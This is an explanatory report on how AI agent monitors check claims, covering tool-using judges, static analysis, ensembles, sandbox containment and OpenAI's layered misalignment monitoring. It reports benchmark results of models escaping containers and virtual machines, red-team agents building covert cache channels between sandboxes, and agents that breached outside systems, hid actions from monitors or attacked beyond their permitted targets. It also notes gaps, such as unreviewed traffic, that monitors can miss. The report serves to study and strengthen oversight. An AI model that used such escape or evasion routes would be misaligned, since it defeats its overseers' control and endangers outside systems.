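
Running code doesn't help check a claim about the outside world, such as the date of an election. For long factual answers, Findeis and colleagues gave their judges a tool that splits an answer into separate claims and searches the web for evidence on each. They tested it on pairs of answers, with errors inserted into one answer of each pair. With a simple prompt, GPT-4o identified the better answer 63% of the time without the tool and 81% with it.

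With the more detailed prompt, GPT-4o reached 78% without any tool and 80% with one. The prompt alone produced a gain of 15 points, compared with 18 from adding search to the weaker judge. A researcher who tested only the simple prompt would have concluded that the judge needed web access, even though better instructions could provide most of the improvement.

A web search also queries live systems, though this is fairly harmless when the claim being checked is public. It brings in untrusted input, since anyone could have written the pages it returns. The tool relies on the language model to judge those pages, so a false page could lead to a false verdict.

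*ProRe* (2025) describes a system that judges agents operating phone apps, to provide rewards for training them. After an agent attempts a task, a language model works out what evidence would confirm that the task is done and writes a goal of at most 20 words for a second agent. The second agent then looks through the app for that evidence, with instructions to find proof on the screen without repeating the task. A language model reaches a verdict from claims based on what the second agent found.

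In one example, the task is to change a transaction from "expense" to "income" in a budgeting app and add a note. A checker could open the transaction and read both fields. This resembles a live check because the checker inspects the same app that the first agent changed, not a copy. The instruction not to repeat the task reduces side effects but doesn't rule them out. Opening a message can mark it as read, and a wrong tap can alter the record the checker is inspecting. Someone can reset the app afterwards on a test phone, but that may not be possible on a customer's phone.

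### Claims for which tools did not help

Findeis and colleagues tested a maths tool on 116 school-level problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve. Each judge chose between the right answer and GPT-4o's wrong one. Judges with the tool were right only about 56% of the time, and GPT-4o with the detailed prompt but without the tool beat all of them. The ranking reversed on another set of maths problems, so the result may depend on how the researchers chose the problems.

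Tools also reduced judges' accuracy on simple programming tasks, by up to 9%. The strongest text-only judges already got more than 97% of these right, so a tool could correct at most three verdicts in a hundred, and faults in the tool could make correct verdicts wrong. Findeis and colleagues think noise from running the code may explain the loss. Text-only judges have improved since these experiments, so there are probably now fewer errors for tools to correct on easy tasks.

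Their system could choose not to use a tool. On chat and safety questions, for which the researchers had built no tool, it fell back on the ordinary judge 73.9% of the time. As a result, accuracy fell by no more than about 2%. But when the researchers examined 30 of the system's errors, it had picked the wrong tool in 9, sometimes checking facts when the better response was a refusal on safety grounds. In 18 of the 30, the judge was wrong both with and without tools.

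The steps that used tools accounted for most of the computing cost, and Findeis and colleagues advise testing simpler changes first. A monitor would also need to use tools selectively. If it runs the code whenever an agent touches code, many of those tests can't show what it needs to find out, such as whether the user had allowed the change.

### Analysing code without running it

Static analysis means examining code or commands without running them. It can give a monitor more evidence than the transcript alone, without the danger of executing hostile code. *Back to Basics* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) tested static analysis on agents that were deliberately misbehaving, so its results apply more directly to monitors than results for judges do.

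The experiments used 1,037 sessions in which Claude Opus 4.6 carried out a system-administration task while also pursuing a hidden harmful goal, such as leaking credentials or weakening a firewall. Another 620 sessions were benign. Six inexpensive models served as monitors. Each monitor first selected suspicious steps from the full transcript, then gave those steps a suspicion score from 0 to 100 in a second pass.

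The researchers compared this arrangement with one that added hints from three kinds of analysis:

- One program linked steps that touched the same file or other resource, even if they were far apart.
- Ordinary security scanners flagged sensitive material and commands.
- A language model listed what the user's task allowed, and a program flagged effects outside that list. The model saw only the task, so the agent's explanations couldn't influence the list.

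The hints improved all six monitors' ability to separate harmful sessions from benign ones. On a scale like Advani's, where guessing scores 0.5, the weakest monitors gained up to 0.21 and the stronger ones up to 0.07. Ben-Levi and colleagues also set each monitor's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of benign sessions. At that setting, five of the six caught more attacks with the hints, with gains of up to 19 percentage points for the weakest monitors and up to 8 for the stronger ones. The hints added 16–19% to the text the monitors read and required one short extra request per session to write the list of permitted actions.

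The best monitor still caught only 51.8% of attacks. If we assume that one session in 100 contains an attack, then in 10,000 sessions this monitor would flag about 52 of the 100 attacks and 495 of the 9,900 benign sessions. Fewer than one flag in ten would be correct. At those rates, the monitor could select sessions for closer checks, but people couldn't rely on its verdict alone.

Two features of the experiment may make the hints look better than they would in use. The benchmark's creators had refined its attacks against other monitors, so the attacker could not adapt to the hints. Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew the rules might avoid triggering them. They also tuned the monitors' prompts for the complete system, then removed the instructions about hints to test the monitors without them, which may have favoured the version with hints.

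In the online shop, static analysis could flag that the agent had used a payment credential without permission, but it couldn't determine the status of the leaked key.

### Tools compared with simple ensembles

An ensemble combines the verdicts of several monitors, or of several runs of the same monitor. Apollo Research's *A scalable monitoring research agenda* (May 2026) reported that ensembles and fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task, both clearly improved its monitors of coding agents. Its agentic monitors, which develop and revise a hypothesis about a session, had not beaten simple ensembles. Apollo calls these early results and gives no figures. It lists running code as one example of what an agentic monitor might be able to do, so the finding isn't purely a test of tools.

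Apollo's results may differ from those of the studies of judges partly because the two involve different kinds of claims. Running a test shows whether a program passes it. Apollo's monitors also look for misconduct such as scheming, where the action may be clear from the transcript but it is hard to decide whether it was acceptable.

Ben-Levi and colleagues provide evidence for this explanation. They used another model to classify 1,200 failures by monitors that were given no hints. In 621 of them, the monitor hadn't noticed the harmful action, and in 34 it had noticed only part of it. In the other 545, about 45%, the monitor had identified the harmful action but then either accepted an innocent explanation or given too low a score. More evidence about what happened would have helped the monitor little in many of these cases.

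An ensemble of repeated judgements can help a monitor with tools catch more attacks. When Ben-Levi and colleagues averaged five second-pass scores instead of using one, the share of attacks caught at the 5% setting rose from 51% to 60% for one monitor, from 43% to 49% for another and from 18% to 22% for a third. They measured this on a subset of 400 sessions, and all three monitors already had the hints.

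An ensemble can't recover evidence that the transcript lacks. To compare an ensemble with a tool, suppose, for illustration, that a monitor recognises a harmful session 70% of the time when it has the evidence and never when it doesn't, that a tool always supplies missing evidence, and that five readings make independent mistakes. A majority vote of the five readings would then recognise 84% of the harmful sessions whose transcripts contain the evidence.

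| Harmful sessions caught out of 100 (all numbers assumed) | Evidence missing from 5 transcripts | Evidence missing from 20 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| One reading, no tools | 67 | 56 |
| Majority of five readings, no tools | 80 | 67 |
| One reading with tools | 70 | 70 |
| Majority of five readings with tools | 84 | 84 |

The ensemble beats the single monitor with tools if the evidence is missing from fewer than about 16% of the transcripts, and loses to it above that. In practice, readings by the same model tend to share mistakes, which would weaken the ensemble, and tools sometimes fail. Apollo's sessions may favour ensembles because Apollo usually makes them by injecting failures into transcripts of real coding sessions. If a failure exists only in an edited transcript, a tool has no corresponding file or database to inspect.

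The monitor's skill with tools may also matter. The Qwen models gained almost nothing from a tool until they were trained. Apollo lists fine-tuned monitors and agentic monitors as separate techniques, so its agentic monitors may have had little practice running checks. A later model might do better with the same tools.

Computing power also affects which method looks better. Five readings might use as much of it as one long investigation, and a fair comparison would give both methods the same amount. Trębacz and colleagues found that their code reviewer caught a large share of known serious bugs with a small fraction of the computing power used to write the code, while more computing power mostly reduced false alarms. When a model had written the code, the reviewer's performance fell faster at low levels of computing power. In that setting, a few short readings could achieve most of the available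 gain, leaving little for a tool to add. Apollo itself still proposes using tools to verify claims when it labels training data, since it can spend far more time on a label than a deployed monitor can on a verdict.

### Honest errors, hostile agents and live systems

The studies that show the largest gains measure whether work is correct, and nobody wrote that work to deceive the judge. GPT-4's programs failed because of ordinary mistakes, and the three agents in Zhuge and colleagues' experiment had no reason to plant misleading files. The gains from running code or reading files may be smaller when a hostile agent can plan for a monitor's inspection.

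In the studies by Xu and colleagues and by Findeis and colleagues, judges choose between two responses, one of which is known to be better. A monitor instead sees a single course of action, usually an innocent one, and must decide whether anything is wrong with it. A judge that is right on 72% of matched pairs could still raise far too many false alarms if misconduct occurs in one session in a thousand.

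None of the studies described here compares a sandboxed check with a live check of the same claim. Findeis and colleagues come closest, since one of their tools searched live websites and another ran code in a hosted sandbox, but the two tools checked different kinds of answers. The studies report the money, time and computing power used, but not any damage that a check might do to a real system.

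A direct experiment would have the same monitor check the same claims with the transcript alone, then with a sandbox, and then with access to the live system. The claims would need to include cases like the repaired double charge and the revoked key. The results would replace the 60% assumed in the earlier example with a measured figure for each kind of claim. A few hundred claims might be enough to measure the difference in accuracy, but not the rate of damage.

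## Measurements of how sandboxes contain code and match real systems

It is easier to measure whether a sandbox contains code than how closely it matches a real system. A containment test can check whether a program read a file outside its sandbox, but a test of fidelity needs the live system for comparison. In 2026, capable models broke out of several kinds of sandbox that developers commonly use, although researchers had usually told them to try. Malware analysts and network engineers have worked on fidelity for longer, and their results show how much a poor match can reduce accuracy and how much work a close match takes.

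### What a sandbox shares with its host

A sandbox runs on a computer called the host. Every sandbox shares something with its host, and code could escape through anything they share.

A container gives a program its own view of the files, the network and other running programs. The program still uses the host machine's kernel, the core of the operating system that controls the hardware and enforces permissions. Containers start quickly and use little memory, so they suit short tests. But a flaw in the kernel, or a setting that gives the container too many permissions, can let the program reach the host.

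A virtual machine runs a complete operating system, with its own kernel, on simulated hardware. A program called a hypervisor divides the real processor and memory between virtual machines. To escape, code has to exploit a flaw in the hypervisor or in the host software that supports it. *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits' account of its own tests, notes that a useful virtual machine also needs ways to show its screen, exchange files and usually reach a network. A microVM is a stripped-down virtual machine that omits most of these features to give an attacker less to exploit.

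Network isolation limits which other computers a program can contact. It often leaves a few services within reach, such as those that look up internet addresses or collect logs. It doesn't protect the host itself, so developers usually combine it with a container or a virtual machine.

| Boundary | What it separates | What remains shared |
|---|---|---|
| Container | Files, running programs and network settings | The host's kernel and hardware |
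| Virtual machine | All of these and the kernel | The hypervisor, its supporting software and the hardware |
| Network isolation | Connections to other computers | Any service that the program can still reach |

According to Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, large companies that run models for customers typically use microVMs or similar protection, but much open-source agent software relies on standard containers because they are fast and compatible. They report that the NCSC advises against relying on containers alone and recommends at least a hypervisor, with a container inside it to remove unnecessary permissions.

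### Escapes from containers and virtual machines

Marchand and colleagues at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark of 18 tasks. Each task uses a container with a known weakness, which is either a careless setting or a published flaw in the kernel or in the software that runs containers. The model can type commands inside the container and has to read a file on the host. The researchers tell the model that its goal is to escape, but not which weakness they planted.

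The "host" in these tests is a virtual machine, so a model that escapes from the container is still isolated from the researchers' computers. The file contains a string that the model can't guess, which makes success unambiguous. Security experts rated each task's difficulty from 1 to 5 by how long an experienced professional would need. Tasks at the two easiest levels would take less than half an hour.

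Each model attempted each task five times and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per attempt.

| Model | Attempts that escaped | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 40–60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% | 39–59% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27% | 19–37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 11–27% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 16% | 9–24% |

The best models did well at the two easiest levels, which resemble mistakes developers make when setting up tools in a hurry. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of attempts at level 3, and no model succeeded at levels 4 or 5. Many attempts cost about a dollar. Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount.

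GPT-5.2 did worse than the older GPT-5, and Marchand and colleagues suggest that a change in training may have made it a weaker agent. A tendency to refuse may also explain part of the difference. GPT-5.2 stopped using its tools before the budget ran out in 92.3% of its failed attempts, and about 46% of all its attempts contained refusal-like language. This tendency is poor protection for a sandbox, because new instructions or further training could remove it.

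Within two months of publication, the researchers tested newer models and raised the limit to 100 million tokens, 40 times the original. Claude Mythos Preview escaped at least once in every task, including those at levels 4 and 5. The larger budget probably accounts for some of the improvement. The original result of zero escapes was also weaker evidence than it looked, because a model with a 20% chance of escaping on each attempt would still fail five times in a row about a third of the time.

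Mythos Preview failed to escape 14 times, so it escaped in about 84% of attempts if it made all 90 that were planned. It had crashed the sandbox in all 14 failures. Crashes also occurred in 20 of Claude Opus 4.6's 31 failures, 19 of GPT-5.4 Pro's 30 and 15 of GPT-5.5's 32. Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure because it would attract attention and leave the agent unable to act. That reasoning holds only if someone is watching for crashes. A monitor that restarted a crashed sandbox and reran the test would discard a warning and give the code another chance to escape.

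These percentages don't estimate how often a well-maintained sandbox would fail, because the researchers planted the weaknesses, told the models to escape and used no monitoring that might have caught them. But the models had no web search and only simple supporting software, so better-equipped agents might escape more often. Although the researchers were specialists in sandbox escape, they found while building the benchmark that models had escaped by four routes they had overlooked, including default login details left in the outer virtual machine.

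A sandbox's owner can also test it without a capable model. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes SandboxEval, which checks whether untrusted code running in an AI testing framework can leak data, change files without permission or reach the network. A monitor's operator could run similar tests whenever the configuration changes. These tests would catch many careless settings, but only those their designers had thought of.

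Virtual machines have also failed to contain a model. Trail of Bits asked GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model specialised in security work, to break out of an ordinary virtual machine. The model used previously unreported flaws to escape, even after the tester had rebuilt the virtual machine software from the latest source code. It then tried to escape from Firecracker, a microVM, and crashed the host but did not get out. This was one tester's experiment on one computer, and Trail of Bits accepts that more time might have changed the result. The experiment still suggests that the type of virtual machine matters and that installing updates promptly isn't enough.

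### OpenAI's tests of its training environment

The largest published test of containment was of the environment where OpenAI trains and evaluates its most capable models. OpenAI began strengthening this environment after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) lists changes that include stronger isolation for untrusted code, tighter network limits and the removal of potentially vulnerable shared services. OpenAI acknowledged in August that meeting the higher standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". In September another model found a way onto the internet, and the company paused training again.

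On 23 October, OpenAI published *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which describes the rebuilt environment and OpenAI's attempts to break it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a design with three layers. Sandboxes restrict what a model may do, virtual machines separate its work from the underlying computer, and network and cloud controls cut the whole cluster off from the internet.

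Teams of agents then attacked copies of this infrastructure that OpenAI had built for these tests. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* (2026) describes three goals: to reach the live internet, to cross an internal security boundary, and to communicate between sandboxes that should have been separate. The agents ran on some of OpenAI's most capable models and used hundreds of billions of tokens in total. OpenAI gave them source code, configuration details and documents about possible vulnerabilities. In some tests, OpenAI assumed that an agent had already left its sandbox, evaded the monitors and taken control of the host. It then tested whether the outer layers would still keep the agent off the internet.

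All three kinds of boundary had weaknesses:

- **Virtual machines.** The agents found previously unknown flaws and combined them to escape, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026).
- **Network isolation.** OpenAI had kept some connections for collecting metrics, storing logs and checking identities. The agents found vulnerabilities in "almost every one of these services" that gave them limited internet access, as OpenAI put it in a statement quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.
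- **Separation between agents.** Agents in different microVMs exchanged made-up secrets through the cache of the processor they shared, without any network link or shared file that they could write to. Tom's Hardware lists three other shared resources that served the same purpose: storage, processor time and a store of security certificates.

The channels between agents are modern examples of Lampson's covert channels. Software isolation can't fully remove them while two programs share hardware. Giving each program its own computer would close most of them but would cost much more.

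These results show what the agents could do when asked, but don't measure how often a model would try it unprompted. In most of the communication tests, OpenAI pointed the agents to a particular channel or gave them a method for encoding messages. 机器之心's *数千亿Token测安全，AI仍能“隔墙传话”！OpenAI前沿训练全面断网* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that in another test the agents received only a broad list of vulnerabilities and worked out the channel and the encoding themselves. Most of the channels were slow and hard to use. A slow channel can still carry a password, but copying a large model through it would take far too long.

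Monitoring affected the outcome. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI said the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding their activity from its monitors. This doesn't rule out routes that were harder to exploit. But an escape that sets off an alarm is less dangerous than an undetected one, especially if the alarm stops the program automatically.

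OpenAI repaired the flaws it found, tightened its network rules and reported vulnerabilities to the suppliers of the affected software. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI also added checks to detect models trying to collaborate. Training resumed on 1 October. Similar attacks now run continuously, and OpenAI uses the results when deciding whether training and evaluation can proceed.

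The agents found fewer vulnerabilities as the tests went on, according to Diario TI. This may be because the repairs worked, or because the agents found the easy flaws first and couldn't find harder ones. OpenAI expects future models to discover flaws that nobody knows about yet.

Public records of vulnerabilities and repairs support some of OpenAI's account, but no independent group has audited the whole design. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, separately reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting the safeguards it uses in production, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two groups had not verified this.

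### Running one program or containing an agent

A monitor that tests an agent's bug fix faces an easier problem than OpenAI does, because the fix can do only what its author wrote in advance. In all these experiments, by contrast, a model worked inside or alongside the sandbox, saw the result of each command and changed its approach. The tests by Trail of Bits included about 12 hours of this.

This advantage shrinks if the agent regularly works in the same kind of sandbox as its monitor, because it could learn the sandbox's weaknesses and write code that exploits them on the first attempt. The monitor's operator could make this practice less useful by choosing a different kind of isolation from the agent's. The advantage disappears if the monitor lets the suspected agent answer questions or revise its code during the test.

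Short tests also allow stricter limits. Trail of Bits recommends limiting how long an agent can operate, giving it as few permissions as possible and starting each job in a fresh environment. A test of the double charge may need only a few minutes, one copy of the shop's code and no credentials. Even if code took control of the virtual machine, it would have no credentials to steal and little time to act before the operator deleted the machine at the end of the test.

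### Tools played by a language model

Containment protects the outside world from the test, but the test is useful only if its result would also hold on the live system. Many tests need a tool that the sandbox can't contain, and a language model can play that tool. This works as follows:

1. A developer describes the tool: the requests it accepts, the replies it gives and the errors it can return.
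2. When the code under test sends a request, an ordinary program intercepts it before it leaves the sandbox.
3. The language model receives the description, the earlier requests and replies, and the new request. It writes the reply that the real tool would probably give.
4. The ordinary program checks the reply's format and passes it to the code.

One model can simulate hundreds of tools, and developers can test an agent in unusual situations without building each one or affecting real customers or accounts. For example, they can ask the model to return a rare error and see whether the agent reports it honestly.

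However, the model writes plausible replies without having the tool's actual data or rules. For example, the shop's payment service may use a reference number to recognise a repeated request and charge the customer only once. If the repaired code sent two requests with the same number, a simulated service that ignored reference numbers would report two charges, and the monitor would reject a good fix. If the code was still faulty and sent two different numbers, a simulated service might treat the second request as a duplicate because the amounts matched. It would then report one charge, and the monitor would approve a bad fix.

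Long tests make this worse because the simulated replies have to agree with each other. If we assume that each reply has a 95% chance of matching the real tool and that mistakes are independent, ten replies in a row will all match about 60% of the time. Some mistakes, such as a wrong timestamp, won't matter, but a payment missing from a later reply could reverse the verdict.

A stand-in written as ordinary code would keep an exact count of the charges, but it would reproduce only the behaviour its programmer knew about and chose to include. Developers can combine ordinary code with a language model, using the code to keep records and the model to handle free-text replies.

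To measure how closely an emulated tool matches the real one, researchers can send the same requests to the emulator and to the real tool's test mode, then compare the replies. If a tool is too dangerous to run, they can ask people who know it whether it could have given the emulator's replies. They can also take failures found in simulation and try to reproduce them on a real copy of the tool. The share they can reproduce shows how many of the simulated failures are real, but not how many real failures the simulation missed. To estimate that number, they would have to start with known failures on real systems and check whether the simulation also produces them.

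A reply written in a realistic style isn't necessarily accurate. The simulator that learned to insert assurances of success into its replies is an example. A monitor can therefore treat a failure in an emulated tool as a reason to investigate, but should give less weight to a success. It can't give weight to either result for the leaked key, because the reply would be a guess.

### Malware in sandboxes and on users' machines

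Antivirus companies have long faced a similar problem. Analysts run suspicious programs in a sandbox and record traces of what each program does, such as which files it opens. They use these traces to train a detector, a model that classifies programs by their behaviour, but the detector has to work on endpoints, the computers that people use.

*ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (2024) tested malware detectors on traces from real users' machines, or endpoints. Earlier research had mostly trained and tested detectors on sandbox traces alone. On the endpoint traces, detectors trained on sandbox traces had an expected performance of about 20%, compared with about 50% for detectors trained on endpoint traces.

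The researchers also found techniques that improved these results by 5–30% in relative terms. A 30% relative gain would raise 20% only to 26%, about half of what training on endpoint data achieves without them. They concluded that training on data from real machines is the most promising direction, though it is harder because someone has to collect the data from users.

A gap like this can arise even when malware isn't hiding. A real computer has years of accumulated files, other programs running and a person using it, so even a harmless program may behave differently there than in a sandbox. A detector that has learned what is normal in a sandbox may then misclassify ordinary behaviour on a laptop.

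AI monitors could show the same loss if developers train and test them only on artificial sessions. Real sessions contain interruptions, changes of plan and odd but legitimate requests, so the thresholds that Ben-Levi and colleagues set on benchmark sessions might wrongly flag far more than 5% of real ones. The malware figures give developers a reason to measure this loss on real sessions before relying on a benchmark score, but they don't predict its size, because AI monitors read language and use other kinds of evidence.

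The study's detectors observed programs on the machines where people used them, and data from those machines was better for training than the sandbox data. A monitor could benefit similarly from records of live systems without running new tests on them.

### A copy of a production network

Microsoft's engineers took a more expensive approach and copied the company's cloud network as closely as they could. The network contains thousands of routers, the devices that direct traffic, and a small mistake in one can cause a large outage. *CrystalNet* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) describes an emulator that lets engineers test a change to the network before they make it.

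CrystalNet, Microsoft's network emulator, runs routers' real software in containers and virtual machines and loads the live network's settings, according to The Register's *Microsoft reveals network simulator that keeps Azure alive* (2017). Because it runs the real software instead of using a model to predict a router's responses, it can reproduce bugs that neither the manufacturer nor Microsoft has documented. This matters because router bugs caused about six times as many outages as human error, which caused 6%. Microsoft designed the emulator to help prevent nearly 70% of the bugs that cause downtime, according to The Register, but that figure describes the problems it can address and isn't a measured fall in outages.

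Slides from NANOG (2019), a meeting of network operators, describe how engineers used a later version. They had to migrate more than 30 regions that customers were using around the clock. Previously, they ran small tests on a few laboratory devices, which couldn't reveal faults that appear only when thousands of devices interact. They then applied the procedure to the live network and undid it if it failed. With a copy of about 5,000 routers, they could test the whole procedure step by step, reset the copy, try another approach and train colleagues on it.

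According to Microsoft's *eliminating network downtime*, the emulator came from two years of research, and the engineers who run the network tested it further. The network changes constantly, so each emulated copy needs up-to-date software and settings.

Copying only part of the network would take fewer resources, but a device left out of the copy may be the one that makes a change go wrong. Gao, Abhashkumar and colleagues analysed past incidents at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and found it difficult to identify a safe boundary for an emulation. With their emulator, Crescent, engineers can copy some of a data centre network's modules and use them to represent the rest, because many of the modules are similar.

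The online shop also has to decide how much to copy. A test that copies only the payment page may miss a fault in how the database records orders, so the shop can test the double charge much more reliably if it also copies the database and the software between them. But it can copy only its own systems. Microsoft could build its copy because it had the settings for the whole network and could run the manufacturers' software. The shop has neither the payment company's software nor its records, so the same approach won't help with the key.

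A copy on Microsoft's scale would cost far more than the mistake it might prevent if a monitor used it to check only one small claim. A copy makes more sense for a company that already keeps one to test its own changes, because a monitor can use it at little extra cost.

### Each connection is a possible way out

Fidelity and containment conflict when a test needs something outside the sandbox. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI let models in some of its sandboxes install software from an internal service, because some tasks needed it. In a July 2026 cybersecurity test, UK AISI went further and turned on live internet access so that agents could download tools and work in conditions closer to those of a human attacker. OpenAI reports that in some cases agents went beyond the systems they had permission to attack.

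Connections that help run the sandbox carry the same risk, even if they add nothing to fidelity. OpenAI's agents found many flaws in services that collected measurements, stored logs and checked identities. Operators can't remove all of these services, since they need the logs to detect an escape.

Each service a sandbox connects to adds to the risk that code can get out. As a rough calculation, suppose each service has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that would let code out, and that the flaws are independent. The chance that at least one service has such a flaw is 19% with two services and about 41% (1 − 0.9⁵) with five. The 10% is an assumption, and the true figure for OpenAI's services was evidently much higher when capable agents searched them with access to the source code.

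For training, OpenAI replaced the live web with what it calls an "offline world", a large collection of saved and indexed web pages. Its agents keep their browsers and coding tools and can still practise searching, but they can't affect a real website. OpenAI says training and most evaluation don't need the live internet, and Engadget reports that the policy will last until better safeguards justify wider access. The company hasn't said what those safeguards would be.

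A monitor can also use saved pages for some of its tests. If the agent says a software library requires a certain setting, a saved copy of the documentation may be enough to check the claim. The copy becomes less useful as the original changes.

Complete physical separation from outside networks would be safer still, but it is expensive. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said research teams would have to work at data centres around the world and questioned whether the extra security would justify the cost. A monitor's sandbox is much smaller than a training cluster, and its operator can often copy everything a test needs into it, disconnect it and then run the code.

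Copying a system's settings into a sandbox can be dangerous, because the settings that make the copy faithful often include addresses and passwords for live systems. If the shop copied its settings unchanged, the program under test could charge real customers as soon as it found a network connection. Removing the passwords makes the copy safer, but the monitor can't test the parts of the program that use them. The shop could instead connect the sandbox to the payment company's test mode, with a test password, and block every other address. This would reproduce the company's handling of repeated payments better than a language model could, but it would also give code from a suspected agent a way to send the shop's data to a computer outside the sandbox.

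## What deployed monitors are allowed to do

OpenAI lets the monitors of its internal agents run code in a sandbox, read records from live systems and stop an agent while it is working. Published accounts of these monitors don't describe any tests on live systems.

Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that, in March 2026, the company's monitor reviewed coding sessions only after they had ended, then sent suspicious cases to people. After incidents with a new model that could work for long periods, OpenAI rebuilt its safeguards to examine whole sequences of actions, because steps that each look acceptable can together lead to a bad outcome.

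### OpenAI's four layers

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, published on 29 October 2026, describes the current system, which has four layers. The later layers use more computing power on fewer cases.

The layer that takes the least compute consists of activation probes, which are small classifiers that look for worrying patterns in the numbers a model computes internally. OpenAI set them to catch as much as possible, even if that causes false alarms. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), the company is still assessing whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it also passes on a random 5% of the activity they don't flag.

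This sample works better against repeated misbehaviour than against a single act. If the probes can't detect a certain kind of misbehaviour at all, and OpenAI samples each instance independently, one instance has a 5% chance of reaching the next layer. With 45 instances, the chance that at least one gets there is about 90% (1 − 0.95⁴⁵). The sample would eventually expose the blind spot, but it would probably miss a single harmful act, such as leaking a password.

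The next layer is a reviewer, a language model that reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. It looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate an evaluation. Internal use of Codex and reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful behaviour) of the most advanced models skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer. For these, the reviewer runs at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up memory. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI is moving towards reviewing this activity at least every 30 minutes. That would help when an agent works for hours before its turn ends.

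If the reviewer flags something, another agent investigates. It can read the monitored agent's full history, find out what an evaluation was meant to test, and write and run code in an isolated environment. It needs to know the evaluation's purpose because attacking a server may be the assigned task in a security test but a breach anywhere else. OpenAI uses one set of investigators to find security incidents that someone may need to stop, and another to find behaviour worth studying even if it poses no immediate danger.

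For sensitive work, a last layer compares the transcript with network logs, records from past incidents and telemetry (data that machines automatically report about their activity). The security investigator uses this evidence to decide whether to alert a person. For workloads without this layer, the investigating agent can alert people directly.

### Access to records but no live tests

The table places each layer on the six levels of access set out earlier.

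| Layer | What it can use | Level of access |
|---|---|---|
| Activation probes | The model's internal activity | Outside the six levels |
| Reviewer | Recent conversation, reasoning and tool use | 1 (transcript) |
| Investigating agent | Full history, and code run in isolation | 1 and 3 (transcript and sandbox) |
| Comparison with other records | Network logs, telemetry and past incidents | 2 (stored logs) |

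The probes fall outside the levels because they examine the model itself. They might detect something the agent never writes down, but they can't show whether a command worked.

As NDTV Profit and Diario TI describe them, none of the layers sends a test request to a live system. This may suit what OpenAI most wants to detect. Its security investigators look for events such as an agent escaping its sandbox or entering a system without permission. A monitor can find many of these events by reading records, because they often leave traces on networks and machines that OpenAI runs. Records are less useful for checking an agent's claim about a system that another company runs.

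In the online shop, these layers could test the fix for the double charge but couldn't confirm that the leaked key was inactive. A complete network log with no request to the payment company would show that the agent's claim to have revoked the key was false. If the log contained a request, the monitor still couldn't tell what the agent had asked for, because such traffic is normally encrypted and the log may record little more than an address and a time.

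### A replay and a real escape

OpenAI tested the strengthened system on the recorded behaviour of the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In this replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox. In the real incident, the agents breached Hugging Face's systems more than 30 hours after the alert would have come. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that OpenAI believes its staff would have had time to intervene.

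Diario TI points out that the replay is OpenAI's own reconstruction and that nobody has published an independent validation. It also reports that the incident began in evaluations where OpenAI had no monitors for misaligned behaviour running. The replay therefore compares the new monitors with none. A simple transcript-only monitor might also have flagged the incident, so the result doesn't show how much the sandbox or the network logs added.

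OpenAI had also studied the incident before it finished strengthening the monitors, so their success on it is weaker evidence than success on an unfamiliar case would be. Agents in a recording can't change their behaviour in response to the monitors, as live agents might if they noticed an investigation.

The September incident, in which a model got onto the internet, is better evidence because it happened during live training. The monitors flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

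One success doesn't establish how often the monitors would catch an escape. A system that missed half of all escapes could have the same public record, because unnoticed escapes go unreported. OpenAI also tests its monitors with simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic and has teams try to defeat the system. Testers can calculate a miss rate from the simulated attacks because they know how many they carried out, although real misconduct may take other forms.

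### Gaps in coverage and response

For models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI monitors every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment where a model uses tools. It also monitors all internal Codex traffic and most work with models that it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking.

A monitor may not see all the traffic it is meant to review. METR and Redwood Research tested an earlier version of the system between 21 July and 11 August. According to Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026), they found that about 10% of the Codex traffic OpenAI meant to monitor might have gone unreviewed between May and July. If misconduct is equally common in reviewed and unreviewed traffic, a monitor that sees 90% of the traffic and catches 95% of the misconduct in it catches 85.5% overall. An agent that knew which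 traffic went unreviewed could misbehave there, and the monitor would then catch much less.

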